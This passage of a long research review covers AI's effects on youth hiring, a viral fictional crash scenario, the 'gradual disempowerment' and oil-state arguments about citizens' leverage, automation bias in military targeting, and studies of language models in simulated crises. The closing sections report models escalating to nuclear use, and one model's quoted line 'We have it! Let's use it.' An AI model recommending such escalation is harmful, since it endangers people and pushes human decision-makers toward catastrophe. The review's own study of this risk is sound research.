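The French study also looked at about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 said they used AI intensively. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that these firms had cut their hiring of young people more than the others, but that their total employment had not fallen significantly relative to the others. The economists measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the difference in hiring appeared, so they cannot show that one caused the other. French law also makes permanent staff hard to dismiss, which gives firms a reason to adjust staff numbers through hiring rather than dismissals.

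AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a Swedish study that found a relative fall of 6.5% in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The study compared jobs within the same employer, so company-wide cuts can't explain the fall. It attributes most of the overall decline in job advertisements to the weaker economy.

Evidence from elsewhere is less consistent. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes two European studies that seem to disagree. The German ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Eurofound, an EU agency, looked at all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young. The share of newly hired young people entering occupations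 with heavy AI use even rose, from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025.

The ifo Institute classed occupations by what AI could do in them, while Eurofound classed them by how much people used it. Eurofound also included everyone from 15 to 29, so a fall among the youngest graduates could fail to show up in the average. But the German figure may partly reflect a smaller number of young people or longer training.

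A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause. In a survey analysed by the Banque de France (2026), euro-area manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster growth in their own workforces.

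Some evidence links organisational decisions to changes in work, mostly for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, though the size and cause of the effect remain uncertain. The next step in *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which lost wages reduce other firms' sales, has no comparable support. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign of it would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and they accept that displacement had not reached that scale when they wrote.

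### Cutting training in advance

Firms can also cut training and junior recruitment because of AI-driven automation that they expect but that has not yet happened, a practice called anticipatory disinvestment. Gizmodo reports that the accounting and consulting firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and that its global chairman gave AI as the reason. Genre and Parpais describe a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. On average, the firms expected AI to bring larger productivity gains over the next three years than it had so far, and to reduce employment moderately.

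Firms' public statements are weak evidence of why they cut jobs, because blaming AI can make cuts caused by poor sales look forward-looking. The timing of the fall in hiring is more informative. The Census Bureau paper found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Some firms may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, but an immediate drop could also have a cause unrelated to AI. None of the employment studies can separate work that AI has already taken over from work that managers expect it to take over.

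Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how such decisions could weaken an organisation. AI produces work that looks like a skilled person's, and managers conclude that AI has replaced the skill. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside suppliers of AI. Later, the remaining staff have more to check and pass on less of what they know, and fewer newcomers learn the job. The paper combines earlier studies and adds no data of its own, so it shows that this sequence is possible but not how common it is.

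One of those studies suggests how managers could misjudge what AI has replaced. In 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers working on their own large projects. The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate of their effect today. The mistaken belief is more relevant, because a manager who relied on the developers' reports would have thought the team needed fewer people.

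The skill needed to check AI's work is at risk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, gained through practice and mentoring. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. A claims examiner who has seen hundreds of similar cases might notice that a medical note doesn't fit the injury. If AI takes over the routine cases, new examiners may never see enough of them to learn to do this.

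Training also has an externality, because a firm that pays to train a junior may later lose that person to a rival. Each firm can therefore hope to recruit experienced people trained elsewhere, but this fails if every firm relies on it. In Clubic's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, Antonin Bergeaud, one of the economists behind the French study, gives another reason to expect a shortage like the one Collins warned of. When firms stop recruiting for several years, young people choose other fields. Resuming recruitment would not end the shortage quickly, because the applicants would have to train first.

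In this cascade, an organisation's decision to delegate work to AI would lead it to train fewer people, and the shortage of trained people would then make its later decisions worse. If the organisation responded to the shortage by delegating more, the loop would become a reinforcing feedback. Nobody has yet documented the whole loop in a real organisation. The hiring figures support the first half, but the second half needs evidence that organisations that had fewer juniors in the past now catch fewer of AI's errors, and hiring fell too recently for that evidence to exist.

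The shortage might not happen. AI may become good enough to check most of its own work, or it may help juniors learn faster. Experienced staff are also leaving their jobs less often. In France, the number of permanent contracts that ended among people aged 21 to 29 fell by 23% in the occupations most exposed to AI, which gives employers more time. But a firm that expects AI to solve the problem has little reason to use that time for training, and if it is wrong, it will find out when the people who could have trained others are retiring.

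### The Citrini scenario

"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028, became famous in February 2026 for describing a much faster and larger cascade. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it with co-author Alap Shah. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how, in the memo, AI agents replace office workers, profits rise, and firms put the savings into more AI. White-collar workers make up half of US employment and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so their layoffs reduce sales, and firms respond by automating further.

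Citrini uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary consumers, because machines don't buy anything. In Citrini's memo, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the US stock market falls 38% from its peak. In the $13 trillion mortgage market, borrowers with excellent credit can no longer afford their mortgages. Software companies default on private loans because their customers now use AI to write their own software.

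The memo appeared on a Sunday, and share prices dipped that week. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Markets move for many reasons, and the dip is weak evidence of whether the scenario is right. But it suggests that expectations about AI can affect the economy before AI itself does.

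Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarises in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Its author, Frank Flight, first disputed the claim that firms were already replacing office workers. He pointed out that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen by 11% in a year, and that a survey showed stable daily use of generative AI at work. This was good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it is weaker evidence about junior jobs, because total demand for engineers can rise while firms hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that AI may lead employers to advertise more jobs that they have little intention of filling.

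Flight then disputed the speed of the scenario. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Replacing office work would also require far more computing power, and the extra demand would raise the price of computing. If computing became more expensive than a human worker for some task, firms would stop automating that task. The memo leaves out this balancing feedback, which weakens as computing power becomes less scarce.

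The main disagreement is about whether weaker sales lead firms to automate more. Citrini's argument requires that they do, which would be a reinforcing feedback, although the memo calls it a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". The basic model in *The AI Layoff Trap* does not support this, because each firm's best level of automation stays the same when sales fall. Citrini's loop needs some further mechanism, such as lenders who press struggling firms to cut costs.

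Flight argued that lower costs lead to lower prices, which let people buy more, and that profits keep circulating because their owners spend or reinvest them and governments tax them. On this view, demand would collapse only if wages disappeared and owners spent nothing. Citrini's argument doesn't require conditions that extreme, since demand could fall if owners spent a smaller part of each extra dollar than workers do. But the objection holds against the idea of ghost GDP, in which the money never circulates.

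Events since February have given the scenario little support. Its first step has happened only in a mild form, as weaker hiring of young people. With unemployment at 4.0%, there is no sign that AI has made spending collapse, and the mortgage and credit crises that depend on such a collapse have not happened. But the memo is set in 2028, so the evidence counts against the scenario's speed more than against a slower version of it.

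A slower version has a historical precedent. The economist Robert Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for a period of British industrialisation, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited it in reply to Citadel's reassurance. Even if higher productivity eventually benefits workers, as Flight expects, a generation of them could see no gain before then.

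Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that workers can gain even when a smaller share of income goes to wages. The average hourly wage equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per hour of work. If automation reduces labour's share but raises output per hour by a larger proportion, the average wage rises. Autor and Kausik estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

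Autor and Kausik's result concerns people who have work, and average wages can rise while some groups lose. It also assumes competitive markets. If labour's share of income falls because dominant firms use their market power, wages would fall with it. Autor and Kausik also warn that if workers own little of the capital that earns the rest of the income, democratic governments may become less stable even while average wages rise.

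## How changes in work reach politics and foreign policy

Changes in work could affect politics in two ways. According to the leverage argument, governments respond to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so citizens lose influence if AI takes over those roles. According to the grievance argument, people who lose work or fear losing it vote differently, and the governments they elect change their policies on trade, migration or alliances. The grievance argument holds only if votes still decide policy, which is doubtful if the leverage argument is right.

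### The leverage argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the leverage argument. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The paper's argument about the state has four steps.

1. States depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, do the work of the economy and the administration, and staff the police and the army.
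2. This dependence gives states a reason to serve their citizens. A government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to grant them rights.
3. AI can do much of this work and generate much of the income that governments tax.
4. A state that needs its citizens less also loses less by ignoring them, so it becomes less responsive, even if nobody planned this.

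The first step is hard to dispute. The second is a claim about history, and an experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo supports part of it. In *The participation dividend of taxation*, Weigel (2020) studied a large city where most residents had never paid a formal tax. The government collected property tax in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods, where the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of these neighbourhoods became about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend town hall meetings or send the government an evaluation of its work. Taxation can therefore lead people to demand more from the state. But the experiment did not test what happens when a tax ends, and people who are used to having a say may not give it up.

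Economists have so far modelled the third step but not observed it. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled public finances in the EU, where most governments tax labour more heavily than capital. When automation moves income from wages to profits, the government loses the difference between the two tax rates on that income. To use invented rates, if a government takes 40% of labour income and 20% of capital income, and labour's share of the economy falls by 4 percentage points, tax revenue falls by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 percentage points as a share of the economy.

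In the paper's main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. If public services grow in line with what people want, the government's deficit still rises by nearly 1% of the economy, almost entirely because of the shift from wages to profits. If the government keeps services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.5%. The paper does not predict which option governments will choose.

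These results make the third step look less automatic. A government that taxes wages more than profits has a financial reason to keep people in work, and it would stop depending on its workers only if it also taxed income from AI heavily. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay by Drago and Laine that applies the leverage argument to advanced AI, suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

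Soldiers and police give citizens another kind of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't treat its own forces too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could weaken both checks. These technologies could also affect foreign policy, since a government that needs fewer soldiers depends less on public consent to fight a war. All of this is reasoning about what AI might make possible.

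### Are oil states a good comparison?

The fourth step has a precedent in rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or a similar resource rather than from taxes. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) traces the modern idea to scholars of the Middle East, who argued from the 1970s onwards that governments with enough oil money didn't need to raise taxes and so became less accountable. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, since states and companies that earn their income from machines would gain little by educating or paying people.

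Many studies have found that oil-rich countries are less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that something else about these countries might explain both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. For instance, a badly run state might fail to develop other industries, which would leave it authoritarian and dependent on oil. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of any fixed differences between countries. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found signs that more resource income went with less democracy in only eight. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

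Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. They argued that a resource curse could not have shown up during most of those two centuries. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few large Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

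The political pattern changed at about the same time. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in comparing each country only with its own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, which made oil look harmless, but countries without oil had democratised much more.

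The reply is convincing about the timing of the effect but less so about its size, because the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. In one of the paper's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect begins after 1980, but by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. Andersen and Ross also accept that they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change.

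If they are right about the cause, oil held back democracy only once governments controlled the money. Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, so a government would come to resemble a rentier state only if it captured much of that income through taxes or ownership. Competition between AI companies might also push prices down until little extra profit was left to capture, and most of the gain would then go to the people and firms that use AI. Wealthy AI companies could still gain political influence through lobbying, but that is a different danger from a government that no longer needs taxpayers.

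The oil evidence is also mostly about dictatorships. Ross reports that an analysis of 29 studies found that oil harms democracy overall, and that its most reliable effect is to help authoritarian governments survive. For existing democracies, some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no such effect, and others find that it can help bring them down under certain conditions, such as in poorer countries. The comparison therefore gives more support to the claim that income from AI could help dictatorships survive than to the claim that it would turn democracies into dictatorships.

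Norway is the hardest case for the leverage argument. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each resident, yet it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway having been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This evidence suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of income.

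Norwegians have kept most of their leverage over their government. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs people to work and to serve in its army. Norway shows that a democracy can cope when the state needs its taxpayers somewhat less, but no democracy has yet faced a situation where the state hardly needs its people.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies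 built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

People can have leverage over a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as it fears them. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would last with advanced AI, because surveillance could reveal a revolt before it began and armed drones could defeat it. They also expect AI to be worse than oil, because AI won't run out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. Both points assume that AI can replace people in nearly every job, including physical ones.

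### Would voting rights keep their force?

Citizens of a democracy can remove a government whether or not it needs their labour. Most retired people, for example, do little paid work and no military service, but politicians take great care over pensions because pensioners vote. People can therefore keep political influence after they stop being economically useful, at least if they are a minority and most other adults work.

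Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to have less influence on what governments do. Politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters would find those laws harder to understand or criticise. Protests would lose some of their force because the state could function without the protesters' cooperation.

Local politics offers some evidence that elections can weaken in this way. Ross describes studies in the United States, Brazil and Argentina in which local officials stayed in office longer when their governments received windfalls from oil or central government transfers. In one of the Brazilian studies, such transfers also led to less educated candidates for mayor and more corruption, as measured by random federal audits. Ross notes that the longer terms are open to interpretation. Voters may simply have liked what the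 officials did with the money, but the increase in corruption suggests that elections had become a weaker check.

The likelihood of a more complete breakdown remains a matter of judgement. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in few hands and breaks democratic institutions, but presents it as a tail risk, which is unlikely but would have very severe effects. Evidence on oil income suggests that courts, a free press and an honest civil service offer the best protection if they are in place before the new income arrives. So far there is no documented case of a government becoming less responsive to its citizens because AI had reduced its need for them.

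### The grievance argument

The grievance argument has more evidence behind it, though most of it comes from earlier changes in work and concerns how people vote.

In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor and co-authors studied how competition from Chinese imports affected American politics. They compared elections between 2000 and 2016 in places that made goods China also exported, such as furniture, with elections in places that faced little such competition. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from local problems, they used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries, which a failing factory in Ohio could not have caused.

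Places that faced more import competition moved towards the Republican candidate in presidential elections and became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Moderates in particular became less likely to win. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and those where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. According to the paper, the evidence is strong but not definitive.

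Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) examined industrial robots and individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used characteristics such as education to estimate which job each person would probably have held before robots spread. They did not rely on current jobs because someone who had lost a factory job to a robot might by then be working in a shop. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do that job and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with more exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for other influences such as attitudes to immigration and the effects of globalisation.

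These findings are puzzling, because people who lose income might be expected to vote for parties that promise more generous benefits. One explanation is that a job also provides status and a sense of purpose, which benefits can't replace. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) tested this idea for AI by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the pay. The others cared most about its purpose, the company of other people or the recognition it brought. One in five said they would keep working even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

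In a survey, workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged". This pattern was strongest among those who valued their work for reasons other than money. If AI causes this pessimism, income support alone may not prevent a political backlash. But the survey measured attitudes only once, and people who already distrust politics may also be more likely to expect harm from AI. Google DeepMind, which develops AI models and employs Jacobs, supported the survey.

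The link between votes and foreign policy is the least certain step, even for the earlier changes. After the 2016 election, the United States withdrew from a planned trade agreement with Pacific countries and put tariffs on Chinese goods. This fits the argument, but election results have many causes, and the next president, from the other party, kept most of the tariffs. That suggests rivalry with China mattered as well as displaced workers' anger. The studies of imports and robots measured how people voted, but neither traced those votes to a change in migration or alliance policy.

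AI may also affect different voters from those in the earlier studies. Import competition and robots mostly hit factory workers, often in towns that depended on one industry. The clearest signs of change from AI are among young people starting office jobs, who tend to have more education and live in larger cities. A factory worker could blame China, while a junior programmer might blame a domestic employer or, outside the United States, the American companies that supply the models.

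### How parties talk about AI and work

Some politicians have already taken up the issue. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In March 2026 Sanders and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. Such a law could act as a balancing feedback.

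Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are not typical. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected the technology with work. The model agreed with a human classifier about relevance in 97.8% of 538 speeches checked.

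AI and work is still a small topic in speeches, but it is growing quickly. Roughly one speech in 170 was about AI and work in early 2026, up from one in 520 in 2023. Over that period, the share of speeches that mentioned AI or automation rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those speeches that also dealt with work rose from 18% to about 34%.

Chueri and Törnberg classified the responses that speakers proposed. Promoting or investing in AI made up 55.2% of the responses, regulating or restricting it 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Only 2.3% involved compensation, such as unemployment benefits, a basic income or shorter working hours. The parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity.

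| Party family | How its speakers describe AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat, in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulate or restrict |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Evenly split between regulating and promoting |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Promote and invest |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | An opportunity, in 80–86% of speeches | Promote and invest |

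Radical-right parties talk about AI much as other right-wing parties do. This is surprising in light of the study of robots, because their voters include many people whose jobs machines could do. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and the danger of falling behind are more familiar themes for these parties than workplace regulation. So even if AI creates the same kind of grievance as robots did, radical-right parties have not yet taken it up, though they could later, perhaps by connecting it with immigration or national decline.

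Parties in government were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity. However, the study examined speeches rather than laws, and it covers a period when AI had displaced few people. The pattern could change quickly if many voters lost their jobs.

Unlike the grievance argument, the speeches already connect work with relations between states through competition with other countries, which these politicians treat as a reason to adopt AI faster. Competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8% of what speakers said about AI's opportunities, and the fear of falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8% of what they said about its threats. None of the figures show that job losses from AI have changed a country's trade, migration or alliance policy.

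If both arguments are right, grievance is likely to affect politics before citizens' loss of leverage does. Displaced workers can change foreign policy only while their votes count, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could ignore their anger. How governments respond to displacement before then could also affect citizens' leverage, since people who live on state payments depend more on the state.

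### Richer and poorer countries

A country can also lose leverage when other countries no longer need its workers. Many poorer countries have grown by exporting clothes, electronics or office services that need a lot of labour. Their low wages are less of an advantage when a machine can do the same work. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme warned that AI could widen the gap between richer and poorer countries after a long period of narrowing. The title refers to the Great Divergence, when industrialisation took western Europe and North America far ahead of the rest of the world.

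Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American bank pays a call centre in the Philippines $100 for some work, and $70 of that goes to local staff. If the bank switches to an AI system that does the work for $30, it saves $70, and an AI company, probably American, receives $30. The Philippines loses $100 of export income, along with the taxes on it and the staff's spending in local shops. The staff may find other work, and Filipino firms can use cheap AI themselves, so the country could end up losing much less than $100, or even gaining.

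Bastani and colleagues found that if foreigners own the new machines, automation can worsen a government's budget even when the government keeps public services at their old level. The income from the machines goes abroad, where the government can't tax what the owners spend and may not be able to tax the income either. Their model describes EU countries, but the problem could be worse for a poorer country that imports nearly all its AI.

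In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe how a few rich countries, which some researchers call the "Compute North", have most of the chips needed to train and run the best models. The "Compute South" has to rent them. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so those two governments are best placed to tax the profits. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing each use of a model in the customer's country, which would give countries that import AI some of the revenue. They acknowledge that the leading AI powers might block the tax.

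Losing exports would also weaken a country in negotiations. When foreign companies rely on a country's factories and call centres, its government can offer access to those workers in return for investment or lower tariffs. If the companies no longer need the workers, the government has less to offer, and it may need AI services that only a few foreign suppliers can provide. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China show that a supplier's government is willing to use this kind of dependence. A poorer country that relied on rented chips might therefore come under pressure to side with its supplier's government in disputes unrelated to AI.

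The concentration of chips and AI companies already exists, but the wider loss of export income and bargaining power is a forecast that depends on how quickly AI can replace the work poorer countries sell. Clothing factories may be safer than call centres for some time, because sewing soft fabric is still difficult for robots. Countries with large domestic markets or valuable minerals would keep some bargaining power even if their labour became less important.

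## How AI-assisted decisions inside governments and armies affect relations between states

AI can influence foreign policy slowly and uncertainly through elections, and more directly through the officials and military officers who judge what another state is doing and decide how to respond. Many of them now use decision-support systems, which gather and analyse information and suggest options that a person can accept or reject. A person still gives the order, but this is an effective check only if that person has the time and willingness to question the advice and another source to compare it with.

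### Less time to decide

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and drone video, and helps officers find targets, rank them and choose weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American army unit in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

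Officers still have to confirm that a target has been correctly identified, judge whether a strike would be lawful, and approve it. Software speeds up target preparation much more than it speeds up these checks. Suppose, for illustration, that ten officers divide a list of targets among themselves and each works a 12-hour shift. They can spend 72 minutes on each target if the list has 100, but only about seven if it has 1,000. Seven minutes may be enough to see that a target's file is complete, but not to find out whether the information in it is true.

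A government that expects a rival to attack within minutes of deciding to has less time to check whether an alarm is false and more reason to strike first. This argument is based on incentives, and researchers have not yet observed the effect in a crisis involving AI.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People can follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews usually deferred to the automated settings.

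Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice about a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the AI or analyst as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

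People with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The estimated probability was 19% for the least familiar, rose to a peak of 29%, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

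Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets were also more willing to change their answer when the adviser was well tested, whether human or AI.

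Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of relying too much on AI, though some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

The cadets' results are encouraging but cover only part of the problem. Everyone who could change an answer had first received advice, so the experiment could not detect errors of omission. The cadets also had no superior who wanted results quickly. As Kahn and colleagues point out, an army can also instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than it deserves, and then even a well-trained officer may not be much of a check on it.

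### Similar errors in many places

Governments guard against mistakes by getting a second assessment, for example from another agency or an ally's intelligence service. Suppose two agencies each misread 10% of ambiguous reports. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same report only 1% of the time. If both use the same model and repeat its mistakes, they will both be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation even though it adds very little evidence.

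Agencies might share errors even if they use different models, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how alike models are. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

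When asked whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. The models differed much more on how far to escalate a crisis, and recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. But seven of the eight recommended this most often when advising North Korea. This shared tendency is not necessarily an error, because the scenarios have no correct answers and the tendency may reflect real differences between countries' nuclear policies.

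The models were also often inconsistent. When asked the same question about a crisis five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Two agencies using the same model might therefore get different advice by chance. That difference would at least warn them that the advice was unreliable, but an official who asked only once would get no such warning.

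### Language models in simulated crises

The first widely discussed simulations of language models in charge of foreign policy used models that are now long out of date. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had a model play the leaders of eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could choose up to three actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination of model and scenario ten times.

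All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even in the calm world, and some runs escalated suddenly with no obvious pattern. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. In one run, its stated reasoning about them ended, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them.

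*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one of each model against itself.

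| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

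Deadlines seemed to make a big difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This fits the worry about short decision times, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

When the same model led both sides, the outcome varied. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each model played only one such game, and the storylines differed, so the results show only that a shared tendency could restrain a crisis as well as escalate it.

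### What simulations can show about real governments

Payne's rules help explain why the models escalated so much. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that tried to win therefore had a reason to escalate and no reward for backing down. Real leaders can also gain by backing down, for example by avoiding sanctions or keeping an ally.

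Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single decision and kept no score. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about crises. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the gap between their results doesn't come only from testing different models. Part of the gap comes from the number of choices in each of Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average and so gave the two sides about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably reflects the games' rules and the way each move provoked the next.

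Neither study gave people the same decisions as the models, so neither can show whether models are more dangerous than officials. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame of a US-China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis.

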